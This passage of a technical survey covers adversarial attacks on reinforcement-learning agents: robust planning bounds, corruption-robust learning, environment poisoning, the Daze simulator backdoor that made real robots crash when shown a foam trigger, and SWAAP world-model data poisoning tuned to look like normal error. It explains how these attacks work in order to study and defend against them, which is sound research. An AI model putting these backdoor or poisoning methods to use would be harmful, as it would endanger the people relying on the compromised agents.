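This is the usual equation for an optimal policy with a minimum inside it. Because the equation takes a new minimum at every step, the guarantee also covers an attacker who keeps changing the transition function during the run, as long as each choice stays inside the set.

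Suppose the hospital robot can take a short corridor or a longer route. A delivery through the corridor is worth 10, or 0 if the robot slips and drops the medicine, while the long route is always worth 7. The chance of a slip is normally 0.1, so the corridor is worth 9 on average. If the uncertainty set allows an attacker to raise that chance to 0.4, the corridor's worst-case average is $0.6\times10=6$, which is less than 7, so the robust plan takes the long route.

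That plan gives up 2 on every trip without an attack and gains 1 on every trip with one, so it does better on average only if an attacker oils the floor on more than two thirds of trips. The robust robot's choice also depends on the size of the set. If the attacker could raise the chance of a slip only to 0.25, the corridor would be worth at least 7.5, so the robust robot would use it.

When the set is large, a robust plan can be too cautious to complete the task. Schott and colleagues show a gridworld in which the robust plan avoids the path to the goal. They limit the imagined attacker so that the agent can always recover a chosen share of the gap between the normal and worst-case values. With a share of 0.3, the agent reaches the goal. However, a real attacker has no reason to stay within this limit, so the agent may face a stronger attack than it prepared for.

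### One can of oil

Letting the attacker choose the dynamics separately for each state and action can overstate its power. Suppose the robot has two short corridors, each worth 9 when dry and 6 when oily, and the attacker has enough oil for only one. The robust Bellman equation above assigns 6 to both corridors, so the robot takes the long route for 7. But a robot that picks a corridor by tossing a coin gets $(9+6)/2=7.5$ on average, whichever corridor the attacker oils beforehand.

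A looser assumption, s-rectangularity, captures this case. The adversary still chooses separately for each state but may face limits that link the actions within a state. If the set is also closed, bounded and convex, the planner can still use a Bellman equation, but the best policy may have to randomise, as the coin-tossing robot does.

Limits that link different states, such as a single can of oil for the whole building, are much harder to handle. Grand-Clément proves that, for general sets, even checking how badly a fixed policy can do is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In the proof, the agent has no choices and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at its starting point. The adversary wants to keep it away for as long as possible, and the longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other state once before returning. Finding the worst case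 therefore reveals whether such a tour exists, a question about networks that is known to be NP-hard.

Grand-Clément showed in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that rectangular sets are, in general, the only ones for which a Bellman equation gives the right value. In a newer account, Grand-Clément explains that the recursion still converges for other sets, but possibly to the wrong value. The error is on the cautious side, because the recursion ignores any limit that links one state to another. This account is more exact than the stronger claim in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that no Bellman recursion of the usual convergent kind exists for these sets.

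A planner can also gain by remembering what has happened. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, one leading to a room worth 1 and the other to a room worth nothing. The adversary decides once, at the start, which door leads to which room. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin every time earns 2.37, while one that tosses a coin once and remembers the result earns 4.29. If the adversary may also make each door lead to either room with equal probability, there is nothing to learn and the value falls back to 2.37.

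### Learning with a limited amount of corruption

Robust planning accounts for differences between the planner's model and the true environment. Corruption-robust learning instead assumes that an attacker falsifies some of the learner's experience, and it aims to find the best policy for the true environment despite this. Its guarantees are regret bounds that grow with the total corruption $C$. Papers define $C$ differently, and the definition determines which attacks a bound covers.

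Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first such guarantee for transitions when the learner sees only the results of its own actions. The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps and returns to a starting state after each one. $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes, and in those the attacker may replace the rewards and transitions with anything it likes. Before each episode it sees the learner's policy, including the probabilities of any random choices. The regret is at most

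$$(C+1)\cdot\tilde O\Big(\min\{\sqrt{|S||A|T},\,G\}+|S||A|(C+|S|)\Big)\cdot\text{poly}(H)$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $G$ is small when the best actions are clearly better than the rest, and $\text{poly}(H)$ is a polynomial in the episode length. The learner doesn't need to know $C$. Regret of at least $CH$ is unavoidable in the worst case, since the attacker can ruin all $H$ steps of $C$ episodes.

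In this bound, corruption multiplies the ordinary regret. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, made it an added term. They also measured how much the attacker changes rewards and transitions, rather than only counting bad episodes. The added term still grew as $C^2$. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to $C$, again without telling the learner how much corruption to expect. Their bound of roughly $\sqrt T+C$, with $T$ now counting episodes, matches a known lower bound.

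The improvement is large. The table gives the main terms of the bounds for a million episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment. The total reward in each episode is at most 1, so a bound above one million guarantees nothing.

| Corruption $C$ | Lykouris and colleagues: $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$ | Chen and colleagues: $\sqrt T+C^2$ | Wei and colleagues: $\sqrt T+C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
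| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 2,000 |

Wei and colleagues define the corruption in episode $t$ as

$$c_t = H\cdot\sup_{s,a}\ \sup_{V\in[0,1]^{S}}\big|(\mathcal T V-\mathcal T_t V)(s,a)\big|$$

where $\mathcal T V(s,a)$ is the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state in the true environment, and $\mathcal T_t V(s,a)$ is the same quantity in the corrupted one. $C$ is the sum of $c_t$ over all episodes. If the attacker moves 0.3 of probability from one next state to another in a 20-step episode, that episode contributes 6. The definition takes the largest change for any state and action, whether or not the learner goes there. The attacker chooses its changes using only what happened in earlier episodes.

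### Model-based learners

The results above concern learners that estimate how good actions are. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, proved the first comparable guarantees for learners that fit a model of the transitions. Their attacker is stronger in one respect, because it acts after seeing the current state and the chosen action. The corruption at that step is the largest relative change in the probability of any possible next state:

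$$c_t=\sup_{s'}\left|\frac{P_t(s'\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)}-1\right|$$

The attack is measured by the largest relative change in any outcome's probability, counting only the states and actions that actually occur. For each step of the episode, these changes may add up to at most $C$ over all episodes. Raising the chance of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.7 can therefore count as little as 0.4, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.21 counts 20, although both move the same amount of probability. An outcome that was impossible before the attack must remain impossible. The learner knows the rewards in advance.

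The algorithm fits the model by maximum likelihood but gives less weight to observations from parts of the environment it knows little about, where a few false transitions could distort the model most. A related method in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) has the learner favor actions it is uncertain about, so that it explores, but give less weight to uncertain data when it makes estimates.

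In a linear MDP with $d$ features, $H$ steps per episode and corruption level $C$, Ye and colleagues' regret bound has a corruption term of about $CHd$. They also prove that, given enough episodes, some environment forces any algorithm to lose at least $(H-2)(d-1)C/64$. With 20 steps, 10 features and $C=100$, this lower bound is about 253, equal to the full value of 253 episodes.

A similar result holds for learning from stored data when the attacker interfered during collection. The loss from corruption is roughly proportional to $C$ divided by the number of recorded runs, and larger when the data cover some actions poorly. More data doesn't reduce this loss if the attacker corrupts a constant share of it. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this in general.

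### Why the learner doesn't have to find the false data

These learners rely on a limit to how far a few false samples can move an average. Suppose the robot has crossed a floor 10,000 times and an attacker tampered with 100 of the crossings. The tampering can shift the estimated chance of a slip by at most one percentage point. The learner can add that point to its margin of error without knowing which 100 crossings were false. If the robot has crossed the floor only 200 times, the same 100 could shift the estimate by 50 points, so the learner should keep a wider margin of error for that floor until it has more crossings.

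The calculation requires a value for $C$, which the learner usually doesn't have. Lykouris and colleagues run several learners at once, each using a smaller random share of the episodes than the one before. If 100 episodes are corrupt, a learner that uses one episode in 128 receives less than one of them on average. It learns slowly, but it can stop the faster learners from ruling out good actions on false evidence. Wei and colleagues also run several learners, each built for a different value of $C$. One built for a high value is safer but has more regret when there is little corruption.

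The robust planner needs even less information, because its policy was acceptable under every transition function in the set before the run began. If the planner builds the set from data so that it contains the true transition function with 95% probability, the worst-case value holds with at least 95% probability. But such a set accounts for the uncertainty that comes from limited data, not for what an attacker can do.

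### How the bounds fit with successful attacks

The guarantee of Wei and colleagues is compatible with the attack by Rangi and colleagues because the two papers measure corruption differently. Rangi and colleagues steer any learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ by tampering with only about $\sqrt T$ steps, and they count only the steps where the attacker interferes. Wei and colleagues also count the interference that would have happened if the learner had chosen differently. Since this attacker is prepared to interfere in every episode, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ by their measure. Their learner would still find a good policy if $C$ were $\sqrt T$, but the bound guarantees nothing when $C$ is proportional to $T$.

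Ye and colleagues measure corruption only at the states and actions the learner visits, but their learner needs a tolerance $\bar C$ set in advance. If the actual corruption exceeds $\bar C$, the guarantee no longer holds and regret may grow in proportion to $T$. Raising $\bar C$ weakens the guarantee even when there is no attack. A tolerance of about $\sqrt T$ adds little to the ordinary regret bound, but the attack by Rangi and colleagues needs roughly that much corruption. Their attack also falsifies rewards, so it doesn't match this setting exactly. Still, the two results suggest that a learner can resist more tampering of this kind only by accepting more regret when there is no attack.

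The environment itself sometimes limits the attacker. Rangi and colleagues use a task with bounded rewards to prove that false rewards alone or swapped actions alone can fail. Control over transitions alone would also fail in this task, because the target policy earns 0.5 over two steps, while a rival policy earns 1 at the first step, before the next state matters.

### When the attacker can change every episode

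No useful bound of this kind remains when the attacker may change the transitions in every episode. If the transitions stay fixed, learners can handle adversarially changing rewards with almost no extra regret. According to Wei and colleagues, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that adversarially changing transitions make it computationally hard to keep regret growing more slowly than $T$. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that a learner may also lack the information to do so if it sees only the results of its own actions.

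The problem is like guessing the code to a combination lock. Suppose the robot must make 20 turns, each left or right, and only one sequence leads to the pharmacy. Every night the attacker rearranges the corridors so that this sequence still works, but the rooms along the way appear in random order, so the robot can't tell whether it is on course until the end. There are $2^{20}$ sequences, just over a million, so it needs about half a million nights on average to find the right one. If the corridors were fixed, it could learn the route one turn at a time.

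### What an attacker can ignore

Every positive result above assumes a limit on the attacker. The robot that takes the long route to avoid oil has no guarantee if someone oils the long route, because its uncertainty set treats that route as safe. A learner that can tolerate 100 corrupted episodes cannot stop an attacker from corrupting more. These limits make most sense where something outside the agent enforces them, such as a locked door or a supplier who provides only a small part of the data.

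Some of these guarantees also hold only in narrow settings or rely on inefficient algorithms. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, note that robust MDP methods typically apply only to tabular or linear problems and scale poorly to complex environments. Ye and colleagues allow more general models, but their algorithm must search the whole class of candidates, and they leave a practical version to future work. Wei and colleagues' $\sqrt T+C$ bound for linear MDPs also relies on an inefficient algorithm, and their efficient one has the weaker bound $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$. Some attack theorems are narrow too. For example, *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* covers only tabular problems and restricts which target policies the attacker may choose.

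Regret is also a poor measure of harm that lasts beyond one episode. In these models, each episode has a bounded reward, and the next one begins as if nothing had happened. If a hospital robot falls down a stairwell, the fall adds at most one episode's reward to the regret, and the robot starts the next delivery from its usual starting point, although a real robot could be too damaged to continue.

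## Simulation experiments that poison the training environment

The proofs assume that an attacker can set each transition probability separately. Someone who tampers with a simulator usually has cruder controls, such as ground height or wind strength, each of which changes many transitions at once. Since 2021, researchers have tested whether such controls are enough to impose a target policy, first on small grids and then on learners that use neural networks.

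### Terrain and wind

*Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid that represents rugged ground. The agent loses a point on every step, so it looks for the quickest way to its goal. The chance that a move succeeds depends on the height difference between the two cells. The attacker changes the heights to steer the agent onto a different path.

This attacker is a reinforcement learner. At regular intervals it examines the victim's current policy, alters the terrain heights, and lets the victim train for a while on the new terrain. Its penalty measures how far the victim's behaviour on the altered terrain differs from the target policy on the original terrain. The penalty therefore rises when the victim departs from the target policy and when the attacker changes the terrain a lot. The attacker trains on a proxy victim, which returns to its initial policy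 at the start of each of the attacker's training runs.

Xu and colleagues measured success as the share of chosen cells in which the victim took the desired action. Success reached 95% by the end of training, compared with 85% and 40% for two attacks on rewards, the better of which also froze some of the victim's learned values. In a second grid, where the attacker wanted the agent to go to the farther of two goals, success was 94%. An attacker trained on one of three simple learning algorithms (Q-learning, Sarsa and Monte Carlo) also reached more than 80% success on the others within 3,000 steps.

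In the hardest version of this test, the attacker knew neither the victim's algorithm nor its policy, and inferred the policy from the victim's behaviour. However, it still knew exactly how the heights affected the transitions. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, removed that assumption too. Their attacker can only change the settings and watch the victim's states and actions. A neural network condenses each observed run into a short list of numbers, $z$, which has to be informative enough to predict both the victim's actions and the environment's responses. The attacker also computes $z^{*}$, the same summary for a run that it would like to see. Its penalty is

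$$c=(1-\omega)\left(1-\frac{z\cdot z^{*}}{\|z\|\,\|z^{*}\|}\right)+\omega\,\frac{\|e-e_0\|}{\|e_{\text{limit}}-e_0\|}$$

where $e$ stands for the current settings, $e_0$ for the original ones and $e_{\text{limit}}$ for the most extreme ones allowed. The first term falls as the victim's runs come to resemble the desired run, and the second grows with the size of the changes. The weight $\omega$ sets the balance between them.

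On the grid, this attacker did about as well as the one that knew the dynamics. It took about 23 hours to train, compared with 19 for the other attacker, and then about 30 seconds to carry out the attack. Its changes were large, at 54% with $\omega=0$ and 40% with $\omega=0.5$. Xu and colleagues describe these figures as the percentage of settings altered, but each is the distance moved divided by about 40, so they probably show how far the settings moved towards their limits. Smaller changes took more training to find, with 300 episodes needed at $\omega=0.1$ and 800 at $\omega=0.5$.

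The same paper also tested the attack on deep learning, using LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. The attacker controlled the wind and tried to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. It adjusted the wind every 80 episodes, and the time to success depended on the victim's algorithm. The attack succeeded within two adjustments against DQN, which learns the values of actions. Against two algorithms that adjust the policy directly, it took three adjustments for PPO and ten, or about 800 episodes, for the simpler VPG.

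The attack counted as successful if the summaries of the victim's run and the desired run were more than 90% similar. This is weaker evidence than a count of missed landings would be, because the attacker's own network produced the summaries and the attacker had trained to increase their similarity. Xu and colleagues also report that the DQN and PPO victims kept hovering in the original environment, which is more persuasive because it shows that the attack's effect persisted after the wind was gone.

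Even attackers who start with little knowledge have extensive access. They can rehearse beforehand and change the environment's settings repeatedly while the victim trains. Xu (2022), *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, a short summary of the doctoral project, acknowledges the further assumption that the victim doesn't notice the changes and keeps training normally. The full thesis, Xu (2023), *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, defends the attacker's access by arguing that outsiders are more likely to reach environment settings than any other part of a learning system. The simulations can't test that argument, because the experimenters gave the attacker its access.

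### Editing the data instead of the world

In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) object that the 2022 attack lacks a workable scheme for changing the settings. Their attacker sits between the environment and the learner and changes the rewards and recorded next states as they pass, without changing the environment itself. This is therefore a transition-record attack combined with reward poisoning.

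The attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it must know which states can follow each action. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the attacker sometimes replaces the recorded next state with a random choice from those possible states. If it does this with probability $\delta$, the learner sees

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\delta)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\frac{\delta}{n}$$

for each of the $n$ possible next states. Every record looks plausible by itself, because the agent could really have ended up there.

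This form of tampering can only make the probabilities of the possible outcomes more equal. In the maze that Li and colleagues used, a move succeeds with probability 0.3, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The move appears to succeed with probability 0.4 when $\delta=0.5$ and 0.5 when $\delta=1$. The attacker can therefore make moves look more reliable than they are, but never less, and must use false rewards for any other effect. At the junction where the target path splits from the best one, the attacker raised the reward for going down and lowered the reward for going right.

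The attack made the victim prefer "down" by the attacker's chosen margin of 1.0, but it was tested only in one small maze, on one Q-learning victim, with five repeats. The experiment also gave the learner one transition for every state and action in each round. A normal learner gathers data by choosing actions, so it sees less and less of the actions it avoids, and the attacker would have had much less complete data to work with.

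### Poisoning through a second agent

When two agents share an environment, each is part of the other's dynamics. An attacker who controls one agent can therefore change the effects of the other's actions without modifying the simulator or the data. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies this attack during training. The victim learns the best response to a peer, and the attacker changes the peer's policy just enough that the victim's best response is the policy the attacker wants it to learn.

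The attacker has less power here than one who can edit rewards and transitions freely. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step game in which the peer plays $a$ or $b$. The victim gets a reward of 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and $r$ for doing nothing. If the attacker wants the victim to do nothing, its best strategy is to have the peer toss a coin, which gives either guess an expected reward of 0.5. The attack therefore succeeds by a margin $\varepsilon$ only if $r$ is at least $0.5+\varepsilon$. If $r$ is 0.4, no behaviour of the peer will make the victim do nothing. In general, even deciding whether a suitable peer policy exists is NP-hard.

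Their first experiments used small environments that the attacker knew completely. In a navigation task with nine states, the peer chose "left" by default, and the attacker wanted the victim always to choose "right". In a warehouse task, the peer set customer demand between 0 and 9 items, and the attacker wanted the victim to restock to exactly seven. The search algorithm found peer policies that achieved both goals, at a lower attack cost than simpler methods. Attacks became harder when the victim accepted a suboptimal policy or when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time.

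They then used neural networks for both agents in two tasks with continuous positions. The victim earned more the closer it got to a goal, but the attacker wanted it to stop a certain distance away. They trained five peers for each setting, then trained five new victims against each peer, so the peers faced learners they had not encountered before. When the attacker gave enough weight to success, its trained peers brought victims closer to the target policy than random or hand-written peers did. The attack doesn't need a model of the environment, but it does use the victim's reward function.

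### Daze, a simulator with a hidden trigger

The attacks described so far make the victim misbehave all the time, so its owner may notice in the first test. A backdoor attack instead trains an agent to behave normally until it sees a particular signal, called the trigger, and then take an action the attacker chose. Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning changed or at least read the rewards. A simulator often can't do either, because it only receives actions and returns states, while the user's code calculates the reward.

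Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, show that an attacker can do without rewards. Their attack, Daze, assumes a developer who releases a malicious simulator without knowing what tasks people will train on it. Most of the time, the simulator works correctly. On a small share of steps, it adds the trigger to what the agent sees, and what happens next depends on the agent's choice:

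- If the agent chooses the attacker's target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again from the same state.
- If the agent chooses anything else, the simulator ignores the choice and executes random actions for several steps. The agent is then "dazed", and a second marker in its observations shows this.

Suppose the hospital robot is at a junction where turning left leads to the pharmacy, worth 10, and driving straight on leads into a wall, worth 0. The attacker wants it to drive straight on whenever it sees a certain sign. During training, if the robot sees the sign and chooses "straight on", the simulator cancels the command and removes the sign, and the robot can then turn left for its 10. If it chooses "left" while the sign is there, the simulator picks a direction at random, which is worth 5 on average. The robot learns that "straight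 on" is the best response to the sign. In the real hospital, nothing cancels the command, so the robot drives into the wall when it sees the sign.

Cancelling the target action also avoids the limit that Rangi and colleagues found for attacks that only swap actions. The agent never experiences the result of obeying the trigger, so the target action can be as harmful as the attacker likes.

Daze tampers with both observations and dynamics. The trigger and the marker for dazed states are observations. Daze attacks the dynamics by breaking the link between the actions the agent chooses and the actions the simulator executes. The simulator's physics stays intact, as it does when someone intercepts a motor command. Once the robot is deployed, the attacker no longer has to tamper with the dynamics. A real object can serve as the trigger, and the robot moves exactly as commanded, so a world model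 of the real robot would have no unusual residuals to reveal the backdoor.

#### The assumption and the guarantee

The punishment works only if random actions are worse than the agent's own. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ reasonable if, in every state,

$$V^{\pi}(s)>\mathbb E_{a'\sim U(A)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a')\big]$$

where the right-hand side is the value of taking one action uniformly at random and then following $\pi$. They assume that for every unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one with a higher value in every state. The intended meaning is that random actions are never part of an optimal policy.

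Taken literally, this condition is too strong. A policy that acts randomly only in a storeroom the robot never enters loses no value elsewhere, so no other policy can do better in every state. The argument needs only a weaker condition, that no state has all its actions equally good. Obeying the trigger then preserves the full value of the state, while disobeying gives at best the average over all actions, which is lower. Rathbun and colleagues add that even a state where all actions are equally good is unlikely to spoil the attack, because the random actions continue into later states where they do harm.

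Two theorems apply to any policy that is optimal in the malicious simulator. Such a policy always takes the target action when it sees the trigger, and it is optimal for the original task when it doesn't. A learner can therefore acquire the backdoor without doing worse at the original task. The theorems don't cover learners that stop short of the optimum, as deep learning usually does, so the evidence that the attack works on real training methods comes from experiments.

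#### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues trained PPO agents on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on four Atari games. The trigger appeared on 1% of steps in MuJoCo and 0.3% in Atari. The MuJoCo target action set every control to −1, which makes the simulated bodies fall over or stop. An action counted as a success if every control was within 0.2 of that value.

| Task | Success when triggered | Normal score after Daze | Score without an attack |
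|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (MuJoCo) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert (Atari) | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger (Atari) | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman (Atari) | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

These are averages over five training runs. The scores of attacked and clean agents mostly differ by no more than the normal variation between runs, so a user who tested the agent without the trigger would probably notice nothing.

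Daze needs to alter only a small share of training steps. In Hopper, the trigger appeared on 1% of steps and the agent was dazed on another 0.3%, about 26,000 of two million steps in total. In Half Cheetah, the agent had to be dazed more often, on 2% of steps. Lengthening the punishment helped the attack more than showing the trigger more often. In Hopper, with the trigger on 1% of steps, raising the punishment factor from 1 to 8 increased the attack's success rate from 40% to 92%. Doubling the trigger rate didn't help, and combined with the longest punishment it cut the agent's normal score by about a third.

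The attack also worked on other algorithms. Its success rate was at least 99.5% on the MuJoCo tasks with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Against DQN, the rate was 96.5% in Q\*bert but only 74.1% in Breakout. To reach 90.1% in Breakout, the attacker had to show the trigger on 1% of steps.

Two earlier attacks that change rewards did far worse than Daze in MuJoCo, with success rates between 0% and 66%. This is weak evidence that reward attacks are weaker in principle, because these two were designed for tasks with a few discrete actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. In Atari, where no adaptation was necessary, one of the two had 100% success in every game. More importantly, Daze came close to this without access to rewards.

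The MuJoCo results show that the agent can learn the backdoor. They don't show that anyone could present the trigger to a working robot, because the trigger was an extra number at the end of the agent's input. The researchers used cameras to test that.

#### From the simulator to a TurtleBot

Rathbun and colleagues built two tasks for robots with depth cameras. In one, a small wheeled research robot called a TurtleBot waits at an intersection for another to cross. In the other, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the camera. The simulator varied its size and position during training so that the agent would recognise it in different conditions. When the trigger appeared, the attack was meant to make the TurtleBot accelerate at the intersection and the Fetch turn sharply left while carrying the ball.

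In simulation, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time at the intersection and 93.2% of the time in the ball-delivery task. The normal scores fell from 238 to 227 and from 441 to 393, respectively. The researchers then transferred the trained policies to real robots and hung a plus-shaped piece of foam from the ceiling. The TurtleBot waited and crossed safely without the foam, but accelerated into the other TurtleBot when the foam was there. The Fetch robot delivered the ball normally without the foam, but with the foam there it spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

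The evidence from the real robots is a set of videos and, for each task, the speeds recorded in one run with the trigger and one without. It shows that a backdoor from a simulator can survive the move to hardware, which Rathbun and colleagues believe nobody had shown before. It doesn't include a success rate, since the percentages above all come from simulation. The researchers also made the real rooms closely match the simulated ones, with nearly the same dimensions and plain walls to hide the background. A busy hospital corridor would be a harder test for both the attack and the robot's normal task.

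Rathbun and colleagues expect the backdoor to be difficult for users to find before deployment. Developers often deliberately add random disturbances to simulators to prepare robots for an unpredictable world, and odd images and random actions could be mistaken for these disturbances. Some existing backdoor defences also need clean training data for comparison, which a user whose only simulator is malicious doesn't have. As an immediate precaution, the researchers suggest using simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they warn that inspection can miss things.

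In all of these experiments, the victim has already installed the malicious simulator. The experiments show what the simulator's developer could achieve, but they don't measure how many developers would try such an attack or how many users would run unchecked code.

### Repairing a poisoned policy

*Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) proposes a three-stage method for repairing a policy after an attack on the training environment. The method relies on a group of similar agents connected to a central server.

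1. Preparation takes place during training. The server builds a shared world model from what the agents report about their environments. It optimises this model to adapt quickly to a new environment of the same general kind, for example one with the same physics but a different slope.
2. Diagnosis takes place before the agent starts its real job. The agent downloads the shared model and adjusts it with a small amount of data from the environment where it will work.
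3. Recovery uses the adjusted model to imagine new runs, from which the agent improves its policy or plans its actions afresh.

Xu and colleagues tested this on ten agents in a five-by-five version of the terrain grid, against their own attack on the heights. Two episodes of data from the real environment were enough to restore a poisoned policy when one or five of the agents had trained in a poisoned environment. When all ten had, recovery was only slightly slower and less complete. A simpler server that only averaged the agents' models did well with one poisoned agent, did somewhat worse with five, and failed with ten.

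They also tested it on Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All ten agents trained with a pole length of 0.5 and then had to balance poles with lengths from 0.1 to 0.9. Agents that learned without a world model recovered to nearly the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes, and the repair also greatly improved the scores of those that planned with one. But the attacker changed the length only once, at the start of training, and didn't respond to the victim's progress as the original attack does, so the experiment tests recovery from a wrong setting more than from an adversary.

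The test with ten poisoned agents shows that the method works without clean training environments, but it needs untampered data from the place where the agent will work. The hospital robot would therefore have to drive around the real building with its policy still unrepaired. The server and its connections must also be secure, and the agent must know the true reward function, or learn it from data, to evaluate the runs it imagines. An attacker who could still tamper with the robot's sensors or its server during diagnosis would also corrupt the repair.

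Xu and colleagues did not test the method on hidden triggers, and there is reason to doubt that it would remove one. A policy poisoned by Daze already works well in the real environment when the trigger is absent. If the robot never sees the foam cross during diagnosis, the cross won't appear in its imagined runs either, so the recovery stage would not specifically correct the robot's response to it.

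## Experiments against agents that plan with a learned world model

Xu and colleagues' repair method depends on a world model that the attacker hasn't corrupted. Some agents use a world model for every action. In 2026, several research groups tested what happens when an attacker corrupts that model, its training data or its input images.

### How an agent plans with a world model

An agent that plans tries out actions in its model before it takes one in the world. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack a planning agent called TD-MPC2, which repeats the following cycle at every step:

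1. It compresses its latest observation into a list of 512 numbers, which serves as the current state.
2. It proposes 512 sequences of three actions. A learned policy suggests 24 of them, and the rest are random.
3. It uses the world model to predict where each sequence would lead, and gives each one a score.
4. It improves the random sequences over six rounds by moving them closer to the ones with the best scores.
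5. It executes only the first action of a top-scoring sequence, then observes the result and starts again.

The score of a sequence of $H$ actions is the reward it should bring, plus an estimate of everything that comes later:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,\hat r_h+\gamma^{H}\,\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

Here $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward at step $h$, $\hat s_H$ is the predicted final state, and $\hat V$ estimates the value of that state. DreamerV3, another common target, instead uses its model to train a policy in advance on imagined runs, and the policy then picks actions without search.

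Small errors in the model can grow because each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose the hospital robot's model adds an error of 1 cm at every step, and existing errors grow by 10% per step because a wrong position also leads to a wrong heading. The prediction is off by 3.3 cm after three steps, 16 cm after ten and 1.6 metres after thirty.

The search also favours errors that make a plan look good. Suppose the best of 512 plans is worth 9 and the model scores it correctly, but the model gives a worthless plan a score of 9.5. The robot follows the worthless plan, although the average error over all the plans is less than 0.02. An attacker therefore only has to change which plan scores highest, not make the model inaccurate in general.

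### SWAAP: teaching a model false dynamics through its data

Hu and colleagues designed SWAAP, a transition-record attack. It targets a developer who trains a world model on a million transitions and later fine-tunes it on 5,000 more from the place where the robot works. The attacker has access to the log of these 5,000 transitions and may change the recorded next state in up to 10% of them. The recorded starting states, actions and rewards stay as they were.

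The attacker has to decide what the model should wrongly believe, and then how to teach it that with only 500 false entries. SWAAP handles these problems in two stages. The first looks for false dynamics $\hat P$ that are harmful but close to the true dynamics $P$:

$$\min_{\hat P}\ J(\pi_{\hat P},P)+\lambda\,L(\hat P,P)$$

$\pi_{\hat P}$ is the behaviour of an agent that plans with the false model, and $J(\pi_{\hat P},P)$ is the return, or total reward, that this behaviour earns in the real environment. $L$ is the false model's average squared prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attacker weighs it. For the hospital robot, the attack might produce a model in which the brakes work slightly better than they really do.

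The second stage edits the log so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model towards $\hat P$. The attacker picks the 500 entries that disagree most with $\hat P$ and adjusts their next states until the small parameter updates made in training move the model that way. The attacker also keeps each edit about as large as the clean model's usual prediction error, so that the false entries look no stranger than genuine ones. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the importance of matching the usual error. Hu and colleagues used 0.9 for most of their main results and 0.99 for two tasks.

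This attacker has the victim's model, including its parameters and training method, and a clean copy of the environment, where it collects 50,000 transitions of its own. It edits the compressed states, not the camera images or sensor readings that produce them.

#### How much harm it did

Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP on twelve simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each. They compared it with a control that used the same second stage but aimed at randomly distorted dynamics instead of harmful ones. They also measured what would happen if the attacker could directly install the false model from the first stage. The table gives the average returns for seven tasks. Its last column shows the deployed model's prediction error, relative to the size of the state, without an attack and after SWAAP.

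| Task | No attack | Random distortion | SWAAP | False model installed directly | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 | 5.2% → 6.4% |
| Humanoid-run | 584 | 567 | 515 | 189 | 4.9% → 6.3% |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 | 2.6% → 3.6% |
| Meta-World soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 | 3.3% → 6.4% |
| Meta-World push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 | 8.0% → 17.1% |
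| Lift-cube | 193 | 178 | 175 | 136 | 1.9% → 6.8% |
| Stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 | 4.4% → 7.7% |

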